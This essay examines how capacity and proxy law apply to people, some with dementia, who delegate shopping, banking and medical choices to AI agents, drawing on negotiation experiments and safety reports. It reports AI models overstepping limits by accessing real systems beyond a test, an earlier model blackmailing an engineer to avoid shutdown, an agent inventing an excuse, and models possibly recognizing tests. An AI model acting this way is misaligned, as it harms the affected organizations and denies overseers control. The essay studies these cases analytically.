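On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. It also completed about two more deals per person. The same buyer bought a broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling it and for $38 when Haiku was.

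Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, which is close to chance. The survey showed them the results of all four markets, so they could compare results more easily than most users could, such as the retired man, who sees only the insurance policy that his AI agent has bought.

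The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading things like ping-pong balls, and they may not have cared much about three dollars. Someone might also reasonably prefer a nicer set of things at a worse price. Most people who sell a house have little idea whether another estate agent would have got more for it, and the experiment had no human negotiators, so it cannot show that people are worse at noticing a weak AI agent than a weak human one.

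People probably notice some kinds of mistakes more easily than others. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake he could spot without a comparison group. Without one, the sale of a lab-grown ruby for $35 instead of $65 looks ordinary. Similarly, the retired man will find out quickly if his electricity bill goes unpaid, but he could overpay for insurance for years and remain satisfied.

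Participants also could not make up for a weaker model by giving it firmer instructions. Some told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or, after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices, on the sale price. The result comes from one pilot, but it suggests that a user who suspects a problem may not be able to fix it with an instruction.

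Researchers can avoid the problem of noticing by building a market in which they know how well each customer could have done. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates such a market, with AI agents acting for artificial customers and businesses. It lets experimenters measure how much customers gain and how easily sellers can manipulate the customers' agents. A user might reasonably want to see such results before connecting a bank account. But the simulation cannot show whether customers felt well served, as Project Deal tried to find out, because artificial customers cannot report this.

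### What experts can inspect

Most people cannot inspect their car's brakes, but they drive anyway because a mechanic can. If experts could examine an AI agent's judgment the same way, the retired man's inability to do so would matter much less.

In some respects, experts can already see more of an AI agent's conduct than anyone could see of a daughter's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. To look for other cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity. Automatic filters selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the scan found nothing else as serious.

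No family could search a relative's past like that. But an earlier scan of about 141,000 records had found only three of the four incidents, because it missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident, from January, was discovered in August. The search was also for a specific kind of misconduct that leaves traces such as web addresses. An AI agent that slightly favors one insurer leaves no such trace, and each of its purchases could look reasonable on its own.

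It is harder to find out why a model did something. The simplest method is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this written reasoning may become less informative, because more capable models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

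What a model writes can also be false. In Project Deal, one agent excused a late reply by writing that it had been busy moving into a new place. Nobody would believe that excuse, but a made-up reason for choosing an insurer might be convincing.

Researchers can also look at the activity inside the model. Lindsey leads this work at Anthropic. The team long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but that has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on tools that could improve safety within about 18 months. Some of these tools translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. A Google DeepMind team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

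Experts can inspect parts of an AI agent's reasoning, using methods that have no equivalent for a human proxy, but they cannot yet certify its judgment as a mechanic certifies brakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Outside experts may also depend on the provider for their evidence. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

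Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". People usually want a more capable proxy, but if a model is safe because its abilities are limited, the next version may be both better at the job and harder to vouch for.

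METR's review was also about catastrophic risks. A model could get a clean result and still be bad at choosing insurance for a retired man.

### Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

A proxy's hardest decisions are often ones she has never faced before. Ms. A has seen her daughter deal with a burst pipe and a difficult divorce, and infers how her daughter would deal with a surgeon, but that inference is unreliable. A participant in the ACPAgent study recalled that his mother had said she wanted a quiet death. In the panic of her last hours, he told the doctor the wrong thing, and she did not die as she had wished.

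People know that relatives sometimes panic, and they can plan for it by writing their wishes down or asking a calmer cousin to be there. An AI agent's mistakes are much harder to foresee, because software can fail in situations that would not frighten or tempt a person.

Developers have tried to train models to behave well in situations unlike those they were trained on. Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in researchers' fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of preventing this. Training a model on cases much like the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits of its behavior. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its misconduct on the test to about zero. The model also improved when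 trained on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well.

This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts. But Lindsey wrote seven months later that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow settings. The experiment also shows that a good record can mislead, since anyone who saw only the test scores of the model trained on cases like the test would have thought the training had fixed its behavior.

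Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were switched off, so the results don't show how often an AI agent would exceed its instructions in an ordinary task such as paying a bill. They are still relevant because an AI agent with a bank account also has a goal, access to the outside world and a limit it is supposed to respect.

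Testing before release helps only if the model behaves the same way afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be hard to find. Similarly, if the thieving nephew behaves well whenever his cousin visits, her visits are not much of a check on him. She could arrive unannounced, and testers can try to disguise their tests, but neither can be sure that it worked.

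If the retired man's AI agent pays his bills for a year without a mistake, that is good evidence about how it will handle next year's bills, provided that the provider does not change the model. It is much weaker evidence about what the agent would do if a fraudulent invoice arrived in his brother's name, or if an insurer's website contained text written to influence it. If a daughter had paid the bills carefully for a year, that would also suggest she was patient and honest, and she would bring those traits to other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues were trying to find out whether software has any such traits that hold across tasks, and so far it seems that it sometimes does.

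### One fault, many principals

When Ms. A's daughter makes a mistake, it harms Ms. A. Another patient's daughter may make a different mistake, or none. If many people rely on the same model, a fault in it can affect all of them on the same day and in the same direction.

The harm to each person may be too small to notice. In Project Deal, a buyer with the weaker model paid about $2.45 more for an item. If a widely used shopping agent had the same disadvantage over a million purchases, its users would lose about $2.5 million in total, but none of them would have much reason to complain. A dishonest nephew would have to take much more than $2.45 from his uncle to make the theft worthwhile, so someone might notice.

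Shared faults may also affect the same kinds of people repeatedly. Suppose that relatives and an AI proxy are each wrong about a quarter of patients. The relatives' errors would be scattered, since one daughter might be squeamish and another too hopeful. The AI proxy might be wrong about nearly everyone who holds an unusual religious belief, or treat any mention of cost as a wish to refuse treatment. Its average accuracy would be the same as the relatives', but it would be almost useless for some patients. The surrogates who feared bias against minority groups seem to have had something like this in mind.

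A fault shared by every copy of an AI agent is easier to correct than one person's fault. If one user discovers that the agent misreads a type of insurance policy, the provider can fix the problem for all its customers, whereas each family has to learn for itself that a daughter acting as proxy panics in hospitals. This depends on someone finding the fault and on the provider wanting to fix it, and a provider that earns a commission from the error might be slow to do so.

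Second opinions also become less useful. If Ms. A's doctor doubts the daughter's decision, he can ask another relative, who will probably make different mistakes. The retired man's sister might check his insurance by asking her own AI agent. If both agents run on the same model, hers could approve the policy for the same bad reason that his chose it. She would do better to call two insurers and compare the prices herself.

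## Which standard fits which authorization

Mr. B has moderate Alzheimer's disease. He could probably appoint his daughter as his proxy, because he understands that she would then make his medical decisions and he has good reasons for trusting her. But he cannot weigh the risks of an operation, because he forgets them while the doctor is still explaining them. Many people with dementia have this difficulty. *The Use of Mental Capacity and Mental Health Laws* describes an English study of older adults in which only one of the 40 people with dementia could make decisions about treatment.

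Mr. B first authorizes an AI agent to reorder his groceries, spending no more than $80 a week. Later he lets it run his bank account, and finally he asks it to choose his medical treatment. He knows the product's name and that it buys food with his money. When his daughter asks what it can do with the bank account, he says it will pay the electric bill. He does not realize that it could also move his savings.

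The answers in this table are extrapolations from the wording of the existing capacity tests, not statements of the law, because the tests were not written for software and an AI agent cannot legally serve as a health-care proxy. The 2023 Act has two columns because setting up an AI agent could resemble either naming a person or writing an instruction.

| Authorization | 2023 Act, appointing a proxy | 2023 Act, giving an instruction | Ontario, section 47 | *Re K* |
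|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, up to $80 a week | Passes, if it is enough to name the product and know he is a customer | Probably passes, since the main risk is unwanted food | Knows he needs help, but "genuine concern" has no agreed meaning for software | Probably passes, since the power is small and he can describe it |
| Bank account | Same as for groceries | Probably fails, since he does not see the risk to his savings | Same as for groceries, but section 47 does not cover property, and he would probably fail section 8 | Probably fails, since he does not know how much the agent can do |
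| Medical treatment | Same as for groceries | Fails, since he cannot weigh the risks | Same as for groceries | Unclear, since the case was about property, but he might grasp that the agent would decide everything |

The 2023 Act's test for appointments gives the same result in all three cases because it depends only on whom the principal is appointing. That is tolerable when he appoints his daughter, since other rules limit what she can do and hold her accountable. If the test were applied to software without those rules, he could delegate decisions about his medical treatment as easily as decisions about his shopping.

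A better explanation could change the answer under *Re K*. If Mr. B's daughter used his own bank statement to show him that the agent could do anything with the money that he could, he might understand and pass the test, though he would still be unable to manage the money himself.

### Keeping the lower standard

The lower standard could apply unchanged, so that anyone able to choose a proxy could also choose an AI agent. The best argument for this is that a higher standard would deny help to the people who most need it. *AI-Care* (2026), which describes an AI agent for people with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, reports that at least 25% of older adults with these conditions live alone. Many existing programs make them go through several menus for a simple task, although people with these conditions tend to talk aloud and ask questions as they go. Mr. B might therefore manage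 better with an agent he can talk to than with a supermarket's website. Sending him back to the website because he failed a capacity test would not obviously make him safer.

Disability-rights organizations would go further and abolish the test. Jussien and Olsson (2025), in *Supported decision-making*, a report for the advocacy group Inclusion Europe, argue that everyone makes decisions with help, by asking questions and taking advice, but people with intellectual disabilities lose their right to decide because they need help. They want the law to recognize that needing support is never a reason to remove that right. Their examples of support include technology that helps others understand what a person wants, though they do not discuss AI agents. According to *Support for decision-making guidance in England*, an Australian Royal Commission also rejected capacity thresholds because they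 imply that people should have support only "up to a point", after which somebody else decides.

Some laws adopt a milder version of this idea that keeps the test. In JG's case, the High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland quoted a rule that nobody should treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable help has failed. For Mr. B, that help might mean explaining the bank account in the morning, when he is most alert, and going through one kind of payment at a time.

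This argument works well for the groceries but less well for the other two authorizations. An agent supports Mr. B's decision when it asks whether he wants milk this week, but it decides for him when it chooses an operation he cannot understand. That is much closer to the guardianship that Jussien and Olsson want to end. They also want people to be able to challenge their supporters, and someone to monitor supporters for undue influence. Mr. B has neither protection if he has only an app.

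Software may also tend to leave him out of decisions. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026) reports a study of about 25,000 AI-written stories about everyday situations such as going to a store. In the half about people with intellectual disabilities, the characters were supervised more and involved less in decisions. The study examined stories rather than purchases, but an AI agent that knew Mr. B's diagnosis might similarly consult him less than it would someone else.

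These problems do not justify keeping useful tools from disabled people. Segura (2026), in *Using AI to Expand Access and Independence for People with Disabilities*, describes AI as a support for independence, but one whose risks, including false information and loss of privacy, are often greater for people with intellectual or developmental disabilities because designers do not always have them in mind. *The AI Quagmire* (American Foundation for the Blind, 2026) also warns against relying too much on systems that are not yet accurate. Both accounts support better design, but neither is much of a reason to let Mr. B hand over his savings just because he knows the name of an app.

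### Treating the settings as instructions

A much stricter standard would require the principal to be able to make the decisions being delegated. Hoffmann rejected this standard for Miss K, but the argument for it is stronger with AI agents, because setting one up often involves telling it what to do.

The 2023 Act defines a health-care instruction broadly, as any spoken or written expression of a patient's goals, preferences or wishes about care, including one that applies only if a particular condition arises. Many AI agent settings have the same form. Mr. B might tell his agent to buy coffee whenever the price falls below $8, or never to agree to surgery. If the rule about surgery is a health-care instruction, he must understand its main risks and benefits, which he can't do.

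The law has a good reason to require more capacity for giving instructions than for appointing a proxy. If Mr. B told his daughter that he never wanted surgery, and a minor operation would let him walk again, she could ask whether he had meant to rule that out. An AI agent might apply the rule as he gave it, in which case he would need to have foreseen the situation himself, which he finds hard.

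Under the Act, an expression of goals is also an instruction, so the requirement for instructions still applies even if, as a defender of the lower standard could argue, modern AI agents do more than follow rules. ACPAgent, the prototype from Sim and colleagues, worked out its recommendations from people's goals and limits. Working from goals may make the requirement easier to meet. The Uniform Law Commission notes that a patient might be able to set goals for treatment but not to choose among therapies that would achieve them. Mr. B could perhaps validly state that he wants to stay at home and would accept some pain to do so. Someone would still have to choose the therapy, and his daughter would owe him legal duties if she chose it.

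The main problem with the strict answer is that it defeats the purpose of delegating. People who can't do their own accounts need an AI agent much more than people who can and would use one to save time. The strict answer would also disqualify many healthy people, who use experts for their taxes or investments because they could not make those decisions well themselves.

The strict answer looks more reasonable if it applies to each instruction rather than to the whole authorization. According to the Commission's comment, a person may have capacity to give some instructions and not others. Mr. B could then validly instruct an agent to order milk every Monday and pay the electric bill, but not to invest his savings. However, this would leave most of what an AI agent does without any test of capacity. Nobody tells it which of two similar insurance policies to buy, so it has to choose, and Mr.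 B is then relying on its judgment.

### Raising the standard with the stakes

The standard could instead rise as the agent's scope widens, its actions become harder to undo, and the safeguards weaken. Appel's approach in *Reconsidering Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy* is only a partial model, because he raises scrutiny when a patient displaces someone else, not when the proxy's powers grow.

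The 2023 Act withholds some powers from a proxy by default. Without Mr. B's specific written authorization, his daughter generally may not place him in a nursing home against his wishes for longer than a set period, which the Act suggests should be 100 days. She also needs his specific authorization to admit him voluntarily to a mental health facility. An ordinary appointment therefore doesn't cover every serious decision, even though he has known her all her life.

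A standard that rises with risk would let Mr. B authorize an AI agent to buy groceries after a short conversation, because he can describe what the agent is for and can lose only $80 a week. Authority over his bank account would have to be divided by task. Paying the same electric company every month is not much riskier than buying groceries, but to let the agent invest his savings, he would have to understand that he could lose them. He could not authorize the agent to choose an operation, because an operation is irreversible and he cannot understand what is at stake.

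This is more useful than a single pass or fail, but money is an imperfect measure of the stakes. If Mr. B is allergic to nuts, an $80 order containing them could kill him. The scope of the authorization can also grow through changes that each seem minor. He raises the cap to $120 before his grandchildren visit, forgets to lower it, and then lets the agent buy new products without asking. Treating each change as a new authorization, as the 2023 Act does with appointments, would be sensible in principle, but reassessing his capacity every time he changed a setting would be too burdensome.

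The other main drawback affects people who need less protection than Mr. B. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used AI tools, mainly for health and everyday support. They interviewed 31 directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14. Protective features helped people with severe impairment but often frustrated those with mild impairment. One man said he had thought he could "just press it" himself to change the time of a reminder, but the app required family approval, confirmed by a second person's face.

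A standard based on stakes would not have stopped him, since a reminder at the wrong time is usually a small problem. The restriction seems to have come from treating him as a member of a vulnerable group. The same thing could happen in practice under any standard that rises with the stakes, because a provider may find it easier to impose the strictest settings on every user with a diagnosis than to work out what each setting puts at risk.

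Providing no extra protection is also unattractive. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* argues that dementia calls for stronger evidence and safeguards than many other areas of digital health. People's ability to consent declines, they may come to depend on others to interpret the software, and much of their care takes place in private homes, where few people can see what goes wrong. These are reasons to improve the safeguards, but doing so does not necessarily require asking more of the patient.

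### Moving the burden to providers and supervisors

A harder capacity test doesn't improve the AI agent. Software that favors sellers who pay its provider a commission will do so whether or not Mr. B can explain what a commission is. It may be better to keep the test for users fairly easy and require more of the system they use. Jussien and Olsson take this view of risks such as exploitation. They think governments should address these risks with consumer protection and other existing systems, without removing anyone's right to decide.

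Certification is one way to do this. Experts cannot yet certify an AI agent's judgment, but they could certify limits that do not depend on it. If Mr. B's bank declines any grocery payment that would take him over $80 in a week, the cap holds even if the agent misreads the limit or a website tricks the agent. A bank could also allow payments only to companies on a list. There is no obvious equivalent for treatment, because the service consists entirely of judgment.

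The law could also give providers duties that human proxies already have. In Ontario, a proxy who has begun to act and wants to resign must deliver a copy of the resignation to the principal and any named substitute. If no substitute can take over, close relatives must usually receive a copy too. The proxy must also explain the resignation to any recipient who needs an explanation. A similar duty could require a provider to warn Mr. B and his daughter before it withdraws a model or changes when the agent asks for approval. An Ontario court can also examine a property proxy's accounts and suspend his power while it does so. A provider could easily list everything its agent bought, but the list would help only if somebody read it and could act on it.

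That somebody could be Mr. B's daughter. He names her under the lower standard, which he can meet, and she decides what the AI agent may do. This is probably the most attractive version because it relies on the ability he still has. She can check the grocery orders once a week and notice the nuts. For treatment, she could use an AI agent's recommendation as a second opinion but would make the decision herself, as the 2023 Act requires of a proxy.

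The arrangement is harder to make for the bank account because the lower test doesn't apply to giving someone power over money. In Ontario, Mr. B might be able to appoint his daughter for personal care but fail the stricter test in section 8. She would then need other legal authority before letting software manage his savings. The test in *Re K* is more favorable to him, since "my daughter will handle all my money" may be easier to understand than "an app will handle all my money."

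Supervision also moves control from the user to the supervisor. One of Meng's participants described an app that told him not to decide by himself and to show its answer to his daughter. She read it and told him what to do. He may have been grateful, but he had asked only for information. Meng and colleagues found that relatives sometimes configured the settings themselves. They also warn that conflicts between safety and autonomy become less visible as impairment worsens, because people are less able to notice a restriction or object to it. Mr. B's daughter could therefore mistake his silence for contentment.

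A supervised agent also has to serve two people who may disagree. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) presents scenarios in which an agent refuses to answer relatives' questions about an older adult's behavior, or gives up some of the older adult's privacy or independence to keep them safe. Suppose Mr. B orders a bottle of whisky every week and asks his agent not to tell his daughter. Telling her would take away some of the privacy that living alone gave him, but otherwise she is supervising an agent that keeps secrets from her. Whether the agent should tell her might depend on whether he is mixing the whisky with his medication, but then someone has to decide that the agent should check.

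Some people, including several who tried ACPAgent, have nobody they would trust as a proxy. The provider's duties matter much more for them, because they have no proxy to make up for a bad product.

### Noticing, stopping and undoing

The case for a low standard is strongest when the principal can easily take back the authority he has given. With an AI agent, that requires Mr. B to notice a problem, stop the agent and undo what it did.

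He would notice quickly if no food arrived. He would be less likely to notice the agent paying too much. Even the Anthropic employees in Project Deal often failed to see that a weaker model had done worse for them. His memory makes some mistakes harder to spot. If he found four jars of coffee in the cupboard, he might assume he had bought them himself. He might also fail to notice a wrong payment from his bank account. If the agent recommended the wrong operation, he would have no basis for suspecting it.

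Suppose he does notice and wants the agent to stop. Under the 2023 Act, he could disqualify a human default surrogate even if he had no capacity, as long as he clearly communicated, in words or otherwise, that he did not want that person deciding for him. The Uniform Law Commission explains that patients without capacity can still feel strongly uncomfortable with someone, and that others should respect that feeling.

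Ontario is much stricter. Revoking a power of attorney there takes the same capacity as giving one, and the principal must do it in writing before two witnesses. If this rule applied to AI agents, Mr. B could authorize one while he still had capacity, then lose the power to stop it as his illness got worse.

The rule for default surrogates seems a better model. Nobody examines an AI agent's suitability before Mr. B starts using it, so it would be odd to examine his reasons for wanting to stop. He should be able to stop the agent by saying "stop" aloud, without having to find the right menu. But an easy stop has risks. When a patient disqualifies one relative, the law usually provides another, but if Mr. B stops his grocery agent, there may be no food in the house by Friday. A phone scammer could also persuade him to switch off an agent that blocks suspicious payments. It would be safer for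 his request to halt new spending at once and alert his daughter, who could find out what was wrong and bring him food.

Warnings are a poor substitute for this. One woman in Meng's study saw a message telling her not to handle an issue herself and to contact her family. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said. The warning stopped her, but she would probably have obeyed a mistaken one too. A provider that counted how often users obeyed its warnings would wrongly conclude that they understood them.

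Mistakes with the groceries are the easiest to undo. Mr. B can eat the wrong soup or give it away, and the cap limits a week's mistakes to $80. Mistakes with the bank account may be permanent. Ontario law protects people who deal in good faith with a proxy without knowing that the proxy's power has ended. By analogy, purchases made before the agent received Mr. B's request to stop would probably stand.

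Another Ontario rule would help him more. If a court places his property under guardianship, anyone who made a contract with him during the previous year has to prove they had no reasonable grounds to believe he was incapable. An online shop might prove this easily, since it dealt only with his software. His provider might find it harder if he had talked to its agent every day. Neither rule would help him recover money the agent had sent to a fraudster who then disappeared.

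An operation cannot be undone, so any protection has to come before it. Under current law, a doctor would need consent from Mr. B or from a person with authority to decide for him, and an AI agent's recommendation would not meet that requirement.

### A user with full capacity

Suppose Mr. B's daughter, who has full capacity, authorizes the same AI agent for the same three tasks because she is busy looking after him. She can understand what it may do with her money and could manage the account without it, so she would pass almost every test in the table. The exception is Ontario's question about genuine concern, which is as hard to answer for her agent as for his.

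Her treatment authorization also means something different from his. According to the Uniform Law Commission, a patient with capacity may tell a health professional to provide whatever care her proxy thinks best. Presumably she could also tell the professional to provide whatever care an AI agent recommends. The decision would still be hers, and she could change her mind before she reached the hospital.

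But her capacity does not help her see inside the software or find out whether another agent would have got a better price. It only makes her better able to look for problems, by comparing her bank statements or asking what a friend pays for insurance. Whether she does so may depend on how long she has used the agent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gradually becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. A check at launch might correctly find that no single answer can do much harm, but answers can do more harm as the user questions them less.

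The same is true of a capacity test at sign-up. In January the daughter reads each recommendation before accepting it, and by December she accepts them all unread. Her mental abilities haven't changed, so a second test would find no difference, although she now has much less control over her affairs. An authorization that expired would help more, because she would be asked to review a summary of what the agent had done and choose its powers again, though she could renew it without reading the summary.

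Not all such reliance is a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, holds that deferring to a model is not inherently a problem or a sign of disempowerment, and that people can be empowered when they see reality accurately, know what matters to them and act on it. The daughter loses little by letting an agent choose her detergent if she does not care which one she uses. She is worse off if she stops reading her insurance policies and, as a result, wrongly believes that her house is covered for floods.

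Duties on the provider would therefore protect both her and her father. He needs extra help with the abilities he has lost, but most of what makes the AI agent hard to judge is unrelated to his diagnosis.

### When everyone's authorization is valid

Even if every user understood what they were authorizing, the combined effect of their authorizations could be something none of them wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control over the economy, culture and government through many small, useful steps, without any AI system trying to seize power.

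Kulveit and colleagues observe that these large systems serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to do the work, so a company needs willing staff and a government needs taxpayers. If AI takes over both the work and the choices, both kinds of influence weaken. The systems can also weaken each other. For instance, if citizens live on state payments instead of wages, they depend more on the state while it depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly human extinction.

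The groceries are a small part of this, though the example is not from the paper. When Mr. B chooses his own bread, he sends the bakery a very weak signal about what people like, so nothing noticeable happens if he delegates the choice. But if a hundred million shoppers delegate their choices to a few AI agents, food companies will have strong reasons to make whatever the agents select. Those selections might still reflect what people enjoy eating, but they might also favor products that are easy for software to compare, and few shoppers would know what they were no longer being offered.

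A capacity test could not detect a harm that arises only from many users' authorizations combined, because no user has misunderstood anything. Similarly, every driver on a crowded road may know how to drive and where they are going, and still end up in a traffic jam. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about software, which could do exactly what each user asked while the whole system drifted away from human interests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same pattern in companies and armed forces, which could lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

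Tom Davidson calls his skeptical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, very rough. He thinks the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power, not with everyone losing it. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own capital, which AI could invest for them, and their spending would keep shaping what the economy and culture produced. He guesses it is about ten times less likely that all humans would lose power despite AI being aligned than that there would be extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

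Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that really served their interests could increase their effective control over what happens to them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a related framework, in which people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Mr. B fits this description when his agent keeps the kitchen stocked with food he likes. By giving up control of the shopping, he has gained some control over whether he can go on living at home.

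This is a good reply to anyone who regards every delegation as a defeat, but it depends on the AI agents serving their users' interests. Davidson himself imagines companies selling AI that subtly flatters and manipulates people into using it more, while customers care less and less whether it is truthful. His concession about power is not very comforting either, because most shoppers would lose influence and the providers of the most popular agents could gain it.

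He is more persuasive when he argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, possibly with the help of AI. But someone would have to notice the problem first, and individual users may see nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions they make. These figures could reveal a shift in control that examining Mr. B or his daughter would not.
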